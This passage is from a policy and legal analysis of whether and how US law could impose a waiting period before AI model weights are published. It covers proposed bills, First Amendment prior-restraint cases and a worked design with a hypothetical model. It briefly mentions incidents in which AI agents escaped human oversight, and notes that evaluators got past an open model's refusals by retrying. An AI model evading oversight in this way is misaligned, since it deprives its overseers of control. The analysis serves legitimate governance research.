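But while the department would have to persuade a judge, as the merger agencies do, the draft did not give it the filing and waiting period that those agencies get first. Under the draft as reported, a developer could release a model while the department was still preparing its petition. A judge could order a hosted model withdrawn some weeks later, but that would be too late for published weights.

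### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's damage thresholds are almost the same as those in Anthropic's draft. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

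The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so the developer would bear the delay. Penalties would run up to $10 million per violation per day.

Suppose Northfield plans to publish Heron's weights on 1 March, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on 20 February. That order expires on 6 April. If a final order follows that day, it lasts until 5 July, and Northfield may then publish unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Officials can therefore block Heron for a long time, but not by simply failing to act, as they could under a clinical hold.

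The bill's weak point is that the Secretary might not learn about Heron by 20 February. It requires a public report "before or when" a developer releases a new model, so Northfield could publish its report and the weights at the same time. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator with access to their records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. This requirement could give early warning about the largest companies, but a smaller developer of open-weight models would have no such evaluator.

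The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes open weights into account in one way, by giving the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered Heron as a hosted service for a year would then have to publish a new report when it released the weights. If Congress added a waiting period before such modifications, it would apply to the release of weights, which nobody can reverse.

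The bill's technical threshold is less well chosen. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets officials raise that figure but not lower it. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, officials could not extend the rule to them. Anthropic's June figure is 10^25, and Anthropic suggests moving to a test of capabilities over time.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points to a capacity problem. The new office would have to write rules, license evaluators, process incident reports and advise on emergency orders, with many of these tasks due within 180 days. The bill's sponsors present it as a targeted first step, and one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but capable of passing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, singled out the emergency power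 as unique.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Critics attacked Anthropic's draft for closing off other routes. The bill did some of the same, but unlike the draft, it left open a route that did not begin in court. It is debatable whether the bill would have prevented the Fable 5 directive, since officials could have said their concern was national security in general.

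### From the Senate draft to the December bills

Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. By mid-September, the draft contained a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

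On the six-part grid, a demand for proof would serve as the filing, but it would come only when the secretary chose to make one, not before every release. The draft would therefore depend on officials already knowing which models to ask about. Another question is whether a developer could release a model while its answer was pending. A second request in merger review gets much of its force from stopping the companies from closing the deal.

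The senators did not settle such details. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Outside groups had been pressing for more. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, independent evaluation of models before deployment, and freedom for states to go further. They also wanted evaluations to cover internal use, citing the summer's incidents in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role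 in AI safety framework*).

By December the proposals had become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan group of three House members, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike both company proposals and the July FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

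The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Their comparison supports the view that the summer's informal reviews already worked like a licence, though the White House would deny it. Under a statute, developers would at least know what they had to prove and have a decision they could challenge. The Act would also end the default in all the earlier proposals, which allow a release if the government does nothing.

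Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, but a White House body called the SI Force had already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

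## Can the US government make a developer wait before publishing model weights?

The US government could probably make a developer wait before publishing model weights, but it would need a new statute, and that law would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if officials had to persuade a judge before extending the wait. The main obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of speech. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as speech, so a careful legislator would write a law that would be constitutional either way.

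### Delay as a form of censorship

A prior restraint is a government action that stops publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume these restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a test drawn from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

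Judges have very occasionally blocked publication on national security grounds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes how, in 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the government had strong evidence of what the bomb could do. Lawyers defending a waiting period for AI releases would need comparable evidence about a particular model.

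A rule that only delays publication can still be a prior restraint, because delay itself can harm speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction.

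Maryland's censors had no deadline. If they rejected a film, the exhibitor had to appeal and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case with dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, but an exhibitor who won could still have missed the best time to show the film. The US Supreme Court recognised that if going to court is too slow or expensive, the censor's decision is final in practice. Critics of merger review make much the same complaint.

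### The safeguards in *Freedman*

The Court did not forbid states to inspect films in advance. It required three safeguards:

1. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
2. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Until a judge decides, any restraint may only keep things as they are, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
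3. The law must guarantee a prompt final ruling.

None of the three older regimes would fully meet these conditions.

| Safeguard | Mergers | Securities | First drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed wait | 30 days, but a second request has no fixed end | 20 days, but most companies give up the clock | 30 days, but a clinical hold has no fixed end |
| Government must go to court | Yes | No, the SEC issues its own orders | No, the FDA issues its own holds |
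| Prompt ruling guaranteed | No fixed deadline | No | No |

Premerger and drug-trial waiting periods do not have to meet the First Amendment's limits on delaying speech, because mergers and drug trials are conduct. Securities law comes closer to restricting speech, since it limits what a company may tell investors, but those limits are tied to a sale. If weights are speech, the clinical hold on drug trials is the worst of the three models for an AI law and merger review is the best.

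*Freedman* therefore gives legislators a reason, unrelated to workload, to prefer a notify-and-wait rule. A rule that lets the developer publish on day 30 unless the government has sued avoids the defect in Maryland's law, which a licence would share if officials could withhold it by staying silent.

It is uncertain whether 30 days is short enough. The Court set no specific limit, but it pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books, which provided a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing. The Court was willing to allow more time for films, because distributors schedule them well in advance and could submit them early enough to finish any lawsuit before the opening. AI developers also plan their launches in advance, so a 30-day wait would be easier to defend if Northfield could file while it was still testing Heron.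 It would be harder to defend if officials could keep declaring the filing incomplete.

In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film rules, which required a court to schedule a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer but did not assure a prompt decision. Most states that still censored films stopped within two years of *Freedman*. But Maryland rewrote its law to comply and kept censoring films until 1981, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, so a system with the safeguards *Freedman* required can last.

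### Bernstein's encryption program

The argument that software is speech comes largely from a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated encryption programs like weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish a program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to the legal website Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both, and he sued.

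The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the history of the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1995 | Bernstein sues |
| April 1996 | Judge Marilyn Patel rules that source code is speech |
| December 1996 | She finds the State Department's rules an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lack procedural safeguards. The government has just moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department |
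| August 1997 | She reaches the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules, but later suspends her order during the appeal |
| May 1999 | A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agrees with her |
| September 1999 | The Ninth Circuit decides to rehear the case with more judges and withdraws the panel's opinion |
| January 2000 | The government loosens the rules before the rehearing |
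| July 2003 | Patel rules that Bernstein has no standing to challenge the new rules |

The panel had called the export rules "a prepublication licensing scheme", which is how a developer's lawyers would describe a licence for weights. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so no court has to follow it. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a commentary written when the case ended, accuses the government of easing its rules whenever they looked likely to be struck down and promising not to prosecute people they still covered. An AI office could use the same tactics. A developer might win every early ruling, as Bernstein did, and still have no binding precedent after eight years.

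Two other appeals courts did issue binding opinions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech between programmers, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. A court could therefore agree that weights are speech and still rule against the developer.

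### Are model weights speech?

Source code is text that people write and read. Before a computer can run it, another program has to translate it into object code, which is meant for machines. Nobody can read a model's billions or trillions of weights as an argument or a set of instructions.

In a paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, Mark concludes that weights probably lack First Amendment protection because engineers do not discuss them number by number. Engineers do discuss the algorithms that train a model, so those are likely to be speech. Mark compares weights to object code and overstates the precedent by saying that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it to express ideas, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit assumed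 that object code could be protected too. The governance team calls the paper a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

The most important recent ruling is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which the Third Circuit decided in February 2026. The company Defense Distributed had challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to send unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

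The court rejected the idea that code's ability to teach somebody something always makes it speech. It noted that robbing a bank may be a good way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. It also compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts more like products than like books.

Most of these factors seem to count against weights. People download weights mainly to run them, and the numbers are instructions for a machine. Northfield's best reply would be that researchers study published weights to learn how models work, much as cryptographers studied Snuffle. Under the Third Circuit's test, Northfield would have to support that claim with facts about Heron. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details.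 The court therefore never decided whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the decision as improving technology companies' chances of getting protection for code that they can show is expressive. The Supreme Court may change the test. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts, and asks whether communicative code gets First Amendment coverage "without more". The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but in September the justices asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The petition was still pending in early December.

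### The case for protecting AI models

Opponents of regulation have a second argument, which does not depend on anyone reading the weights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) contends that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, both because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and because a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent Supreme Court case about editorial control. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment applies directly to open models and limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use.

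Courts have barely begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects a language model's output. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) recounts that the first judge to face the question, in 2025, was "not prepared" at an early stage of the case to hold that such output is speech. The case then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot answers deserve protection. Even some people who want to bring First Amendment lawsuits over AI consider the slogan "code is speech" inadequate. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called for moving past it and finding cases with better facts.

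Protection for a model's answers would not automatically extend to its weights. Users who can question a hosted copy of Heron still receive its ideas, so a 30-day delay in publishing the weights would take away little of what Barthold wants to protect. The argument for protecting the weights is stronger if Northfield offers no hosted version, or if users want to retrain the model to express something that Northfield's safeguards block.

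Mark also thinks courts would probably protect text that people create with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech. This may explain why the paper classes limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint even though it expresses doubt that weights are speech, but it doesn't make the connection explicit. It advises assuming a high level of protection and writing the law accordingly, which is sensible because adding safeguards beforehand is less burdensome than losing a lawsuit.

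### How strictly would a court examine the rule?

If the First Amendment applies, how hard the rule is to defend depends largely on whether it targets the content of a model's output. A content-based law singles out particular topics or views, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law must meet an easier test. In a 2002 case about permits for Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit rules do not need all the *Freedman* safeguards.

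A waiting period that applied to every model above some level of computing power would look neutral, but the government's grounds for objecting to a particular release are harder to classify. Testers find out whether Heron could help somebody build a biological weapon by asking it questions and reading the answers, so a judge might conclude that the government is objecting to text. Mark expects that such tests could survive even the stricter standard, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. But that case involved help for named organisations, whereas a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone, so the precedent supports the government's position without settling the question.

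The government would have a stronger case if it objected to what a model can do. A test of whether Heron can break into a computer network by itself measures a function, like the DVD program's ability to unlock discs. If the government instead tested whether Heron gives offensive or politically slanted answers, courts would apply the strictest review and probably strike the test down.

### The encryption e-mail rule

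US law already has a rule for people who openly publish encryption source code. When the government loosened its encryption controls in January 2000, it exempted publicly available source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Publishers had to e-mail the code's web address to the Commerce Department's export bureau and the National Security Agency (Goodwin 2021). This notice was a condition of release from export controls, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but publishers did not have to wait for an answer.

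The closest existing precedent for open-weight releases is the e-mail rule for encryption source code, which requires publishers to notify the government but not to wait for approval. Bernstein argued that even these looser rules were a prior restraint, but he lost on standing, so no court decided whether he was right. Publishers have put up with the e-mail rule, but that doesn't show that the Constitution allows it.

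The government later dropped most of the notice requirement, which Goodwin called a "subtle but important win for free speech". Since 29 March 2021, source code that uses standard cryptography has been exempt from the licensing rules as soon as its author publishes it online, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. Publishers must still send notice of "non-standard cryptography", but Arnold & Porter (2021) expected the vast majority of public encryption code to be exempt. The export bureau estimated that this and related changes would cut e-mail notifications by 80%, JD Supra reports.

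Encryption rules loosened over time, while those for drugs and chemicals tightened. The government first required a licence for encryption code, then only a notice, and now requires neither for most code. It still requires notice of code that uses unfamiliar methods, about which officials have the most to learn. An AI law could likewise exempt models no more capable than those already available for download. But late notice would do more harm with a model that could help cause an epidemic. It did little harm with encryption, since the main worry was that foreigners would keep secrets from American intelligence agencies.

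### Where the legal power would come from

No federal agency currently has clear authority to impose a general waiting period, and the June 2026 White House order expressly created none. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can write standards and organise voluntary commitments but, as Mark points out, cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them.

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an earlier AI order, lets the government collect information, so it might support a duty to report large training runs. But Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark doubts that it could justify keeping a model off the market. The government could also try export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Using it to stop an American from publishing files openly would reopen the legal dispute with Bernstein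 that the government avoided resolving.

Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for an agency to impose a waiting period without clear statutory authority. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A general instruction from Congress to the Commerce Department to "promote safe AI" would therefore be a weak basis for a waiting period. Congress should specify in law that a developer may not publish certain weights until a set period has passed.

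Congress would also save time by putting the main terms in the statute. If it left them to an agency, White House review of the draft rule could take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version up to 90 more. Those steps could take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could exempt the agency from some of them, but the agency would still have to justify its choices with evidence. A judge may reject a burdensome filing requirement even when the agency's power to impose one is clear, as in the Texas ruling against the FTC's longer merger form.

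### What would help a wait survive in court

The most valuable protection is a deadline that binds the government. Suppose Northfield files on 1 March and the office goes to court on 30 March. If the statute gives the judge 20 days, the judge must rule by 19 April. If the judge misses that date, the restraint should end unless the judge finds a specific reason to extend it briefly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would keep the commerce secretary's order in force while the developer challenged it, which leaves the developer to sue, although *Freedman* puts that burden on the government. The court petition in Anthropic's draft bill is more consistent with *Freedman*.

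The wait should also cover as little expression as possible. Bernstein could not publish his paper or his source code, and the ban on the paper was especially hard to defend. A law that delayed only the weights would leave Northfield free to describe Heron, publish its training code and criticise the government. Allowing hosted access during the wait would also help, because courts ask whether a content-neutral rule leaves people other ways to communicate.

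Secret evidence would be harder to accommodate. The Court in *Freedman* wanted a judge to decide after hearing both sides, but the current federal test for dangerous hacking ability is classified. A judge could hold closed hearings and let lawyers with security clearances see the results. Northfield would still need to know enough about the alleged danger to respond to it, and officials might sometimes prefer to allow a model's release rather than reveal how they test it.

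## How would a waiting period for open-weight releases have to be built?

Merger review is the best starting point for a waiting period on open-weight releases. Its default, that a deal may close when the waiting period ends, has survived for 50 years. To stop a deal, the government has to persuade a judge, and the same requirement would help an AI law withstand a First Amendment challenge. But Congress could not simply copy the merger statute, because publishing weights differs from merging companies or testing drugs in ways that affect most of the design.

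### How weights differ from mergers and drugs

For an AI office, the waiting period would be the last chance to act on an open-weight release. Under the premerger statute, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2011), the government may still sue after it has let the waiting period run out, and the FDA can suspend a drug trial that has already begun. Neither power would help much once a model's weights are published. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, publication permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

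Reviewers would also be testing a model that can change after its release. A drug's chemistry stays the same after a trial starts, but people can retrain published weights and connect them to new tools. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected.

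An office that examined GLM-5.2 in June could have described it accurately and still missed what the same base model would do two months later. This case probably overstates how much outsiders would add to a model after its release, because few could match Z.ai's skill or budget. But reviewers should at least retrain a copy and test it without its safeguards. CAISI (2026) warns that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those resist hostile prompts. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

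A delay also takes up a larger share of a model's useful life than of a merger's. The dates in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only 84 days apart. A 30-day wait would take up more than a third of that interval, and an 80-day wait nearly all of it. Merging companies also lose money while they wait, but they usually expect to stay together for many years.

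Finally, a foreign developer may publish similar weights while an American one is waiting. Anyone with an internet connection can download a Chinese model, for example, on the day of its release. An American drug sponsor may also lose a race to a foreign rival, but the rival still needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug in the United States.

### A design in six parts

The table gives one workable design. The time limits of three and ten days are illustrative.

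| Part | Design | Where it comes from | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Publishing the weights of a model above a compute threshold, unless it is no more dangerous than models already available for download | State AI laws and the EPA's list of existing chemicals | Doubt about who must file, and reviews that achieve nothing |
| Filing | A fixed list of test results and a working copy of the model | The merger form and the drug-trial application | Open-ended demands |
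| Start of the clock | Receipt of every item on the list, with three working days for officials to name anything missing | Merger review, with a number added | Officials gaining time by calling filings incomplete |
| Extension | One request on listed grounds, then 30 days after the answer | The second request in merger review | Repeated restarts, as with thalidomide |
| Default outcome | Release allowed | Mergers, securities and first drug trials | Delay through inaction |
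| Who must go to court | The office, which may stop a release for up to ten days while a judge decides | Merger review and the clinical hold | Vetoes that no judge has examined, and harm before a judge can act |

### Who has to file?

A developer should be able to tell whether the rule applies without asking the office. A threshold based on training compute allows this, but a fixed one misses models that reach the same abilities with less compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how California legislators addressed this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One version also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that clause and excluded models that cost $100 million or less to train. The earlier version would have covered more models as training methods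 improved, whereas the final one would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper. A rule about dangerous abilities should not shrink in this way.

Another option in the paper is to ask whether a model is new to regulators. Under chemicals law, the EPA keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and a chemical that is not on the list counts as new. An AI office could similarly publish the scores of the strongest downloadable models on a few tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that had used more than, say, 10^25 operations would run the same tests and file only if its model beat one of those scores by a set margin. As stronger open models appeared, the rule would stop covering weaker ones without new legislation.

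This trigger would rely on developers to test their own models, so Northfield could avoid a filing by testing Heron carelessly and recording a low score. Penalties for false reports would help, as would a power to demand a filing from a developer that had not made one. But the merger agencies' record with deals below the reporting threshold suggests that the office could not rely on that power alone.

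The rule also has to cover new versions of old models. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, so that developers can keep releasing small updates. SB 1047 would have covered a retrained model if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. GLM-5.3 suggests that test scores would be a better guide, because a developer can greatly increase a model's hacking ability without training a new base model.

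### A short filing and a clock that officials cannot hold back

The filing should contain only what reviewers need to start work: a copy of the model they can run and retrain, a version without safeguards, the developer's test results for a short list of dangers, and a plain account of how the developer trained the model. Specifying these contents in the statute would reduce the risk of a ruling like the one in Texas against the longer merger form.

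The merger rules, in eCFR, require the agencies to notify companies "promptly" of any deficiency, and the clock then starts only when the agencies receive a filing that complies. The rules don't define "promptly", so a hostile office could wait until day 29. An AI law could give officials three working days to name a missing item and treat the filing as complete if they named none. If Northfield later had to correct something, the clock should pause until it did, then resume. Under the securities rule, an amendment normally restarts the whole period, which would give Northfield a reason to keep quiet about small errors.

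A strict clock would have stopped Frances Kelsey from restarting the wait for thalidomide. A law with such a clock must therefore also give officials who have doubts like hers a workable power to object.

Thirty days seems long enough for an initial assessment. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It tested general ability, hacking, biology questions and resistance to misuse. But this is a single case, and CAISI could download the model without negotiating over access. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may also take much longer than asking it biology questions. The number of filings should be manageable. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government team might assess them faster than private firms could. Open-weight developers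 outside that group would add to the number of filings.

Clearance should also expire. Under the merger rules, companies must file again if they don't close their deal within a year after the waiting period ends. A year is too long for AI, because the tools that people can connect to a model change quickly. If Northfield completed the waiting period in spring but had not published Heron by autumn, a new filing would let reviewers repeat the tests with current tools.

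### An 80-day example

Review of most filings should end after the first 30 days. For the rest, an AI law could copy the second request from merger review, which gives the agency 30 more days after the company fully answers. The law could also list the grounds for such a request. The office might have to show, for instance, that Heron had exceeded a published danger level in a test, or that two sets of results disagreed.

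| Date in 2027 | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Northfield files a complete notice that it plans to publish Heron's weights | 0 |
| 31 March | The office sends a second request on the last day of the first period | 30 |
| 20 April | Northfield supplies everything the office asked for | 50 |
| 20 May | The second period ends and Northfield may publish | 80 |

Officials have 60 of the 80 days, and Northfield uses the other 20 to answer. If it had answered on 5 April, the wait would have ended on 5 May. In the official example in the merger rules, the total is similar, at 74 days. The agency asks for more information on day 26, the slower of the two companies answers on day 44, and the period ends 30 days later.

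Real merger investigations last far longer, mainly because companies need months to answer a broad request. An AI law would have to limit the request as well as the extension. It could let officials request only existing records and tests that take no more than two weeks. It could also copy the merger statute by letting a company appeal an excessive request to a senior official, and give that official five days to decide. It should also bar officials from asking Northfield for a timing agreement.

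It is safer to limit the time that officials can take than the total number of days, so that a developer who answers late lengthens its own wait. A limit on total days would be simpler, but a developer could answer late to shorten the review. If the wait always ended on day 80, Northfield could send its answer on day 79 and leave officials one day to read it.

The other two templates give very different results from the same filing date.

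| Template | What happens after 1 March | If the office never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Second request on 31 March, answer on 20 April, wait over on 20 May | Northfield may publish on 20 May |
| Securities, using the statutory clock | The day of filing counts as day 1, so the filing takes effect on day 20, 20 March, unless the office issues an order | Northfield may publish on 20 March |
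| Securities, with a delaying amendment | Comments and revisions, with no fixed end | Northfield may not publish |
| First drug trials | Hold on 30 March, full response on 20 April, reply due on 20 May | Northfield may not publish |

The merger and drug-trial templates share the date of 20 May, but its consequences differ. If the regulator stays silent, a merger can go ahead even after a second request, whereas a drug trial on hold can't proceed until the FDA says it may.

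The securities template is the least suitable for AI. Twenty days is probably too short for testing, and companies usually waive the deadline, which would leave Northfield with no date on which it could release. An AI law should therefore prohibit waivers. Northfield could still choose to wait longer, but the office could not make favorable treatment depend on it.

### What if the office runs out of time?

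Release by default, which OpenAI also proposes, is the most disputed part of the design. One argument for it is that developers cannot control how much money Congress gives the office, and a rule that made them wait whenever the office was short of money would let officials block a model by doing nothing, as happens with new chemicals. Delay would also hurt small developers more than large ones, because a company with one product has nothing else to sell while it waits.

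Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. A developer might even file in a busy month in the hope that nobody would look closely, and once the weights were published, no later remedy would help much.

Congress could reduce the risk and still let releases proceed by default. It could give the office one automatic 15-day extension if the office had not run its standard tests, and require it to hand the case to an outside evaluator if it still could not finish. Congress could also let silence permit the release only if Heron stayed below a published danger level. If Heron exceeded that level on a test for helping to make biological weapons, Northfield would need explicit approval, much as some emergency drug research does.

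Whether to accept release by default depends mostly on how dangerous an unexamined model is likely to be. The default seems reasonable for a model slightly better than those already available for download. It is much harder to defend for a model with a large jump in a dangerous ability, particularly if the office is short of staff. But an approval requirement for such models would face a harder test in court, and officials would have an incentive to set the danger threshold low enough to cover almost every model.

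### Who should be able to stop a release?

The second dispute is whether officials may stop a release themselves or must first persuade a judge. A court requirement protects developers against a mistaken or politically motivated order. It also makes officials collect evidence, and it fits the rule in *Freedman* that a censor must go to court. After the Fable 5 directive, this protection may look valuable even to people who want strict rules.

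People who favour direct orders point out that a judge may need weeks to understand the evidence, while publishing a file takes minutes. The FDA faced a similar argument over clinical holds. Some commenters wanted the agency to impose a hold only after the sponsor had used up every appeal, unless patients were in danger. The agency's reply, reproduced in FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, was that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time to decide. A short waiting period also needs procedures that work quickly, because officials may discover the danger on the last day.

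A brief emergency order would partly address both concerns. Suppose that on 19 May the office finds that Heron can break into hospital networks. It could order Northfield not to publish before 29 May, but it would have until 22 May to ask a court to extend the order. If the court had not done so by 29 May, the order would lapse and Northfield could publish. The office could use this power only once for each filing.

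Anthropic suggests other limits that would fit such a power. One is to let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and not on its own view of the danger. This has a serious drawback for open weights, because officials who found a danger that the evaluators had missed could not stop the release. Another limit is to require the same treatment for models with the same abilities. That would have been useful in June, when observers could not tell why the government had singled out one company.

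Some critics distrust the motives behind any proposal to let the government block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposals would renew accusations that it wanted strict rules to protect its own position. A waiting period that applied only to open weights would help companies that sell hosted models, since it would slow their free competitors. Axios reports that the White House's August framework excludes open models altogether, which biases it in the opposite direction. But a rule can be justified even if it benefits a company, and the difficulty of recalling weights is a reason to treat their publication differently.

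### How long should the wait be?

Legislators can set the length of the waiting period by adding days as long as the harm each extra day is expected to prevent outweighs what is lost by waiting. During an extra day, reviewers may find a danger that lets the office stop the release, and defenders may fix weak software or prepare in other ways. Merely postponing an attack by a day prevents very little harm.

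To put this into numbers, let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the damage it would do if published, and h the chance that reviewers find the danger on any given day if they have not found it already. Let D be the value of one day of defensive preparation and C the cost of one day's delay to the developer and everyone who would use the model. Day t is then worth waiting for if

p × H × h × (1 − h)^(t − 1) + D > C.

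All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of being dangerous and would cause $50 billion of damage if it were, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Each day, reviewers have a 5% chance of finding the danger. A day of preparation is worth $1 million, and a day's delay costs $10 million.

| Day | Averted by review ($ million) | Averted by preparation ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Total if a similar model is already public ($ million) |
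|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 51.0 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 1 | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 1 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| 34 | 9.2 | 1 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 35 | 8.7 | 1 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The benefit falls over time because reviewers are likely to find an obvious danger early. It drops below $10 million on day 35, so the best wait is 34 days.

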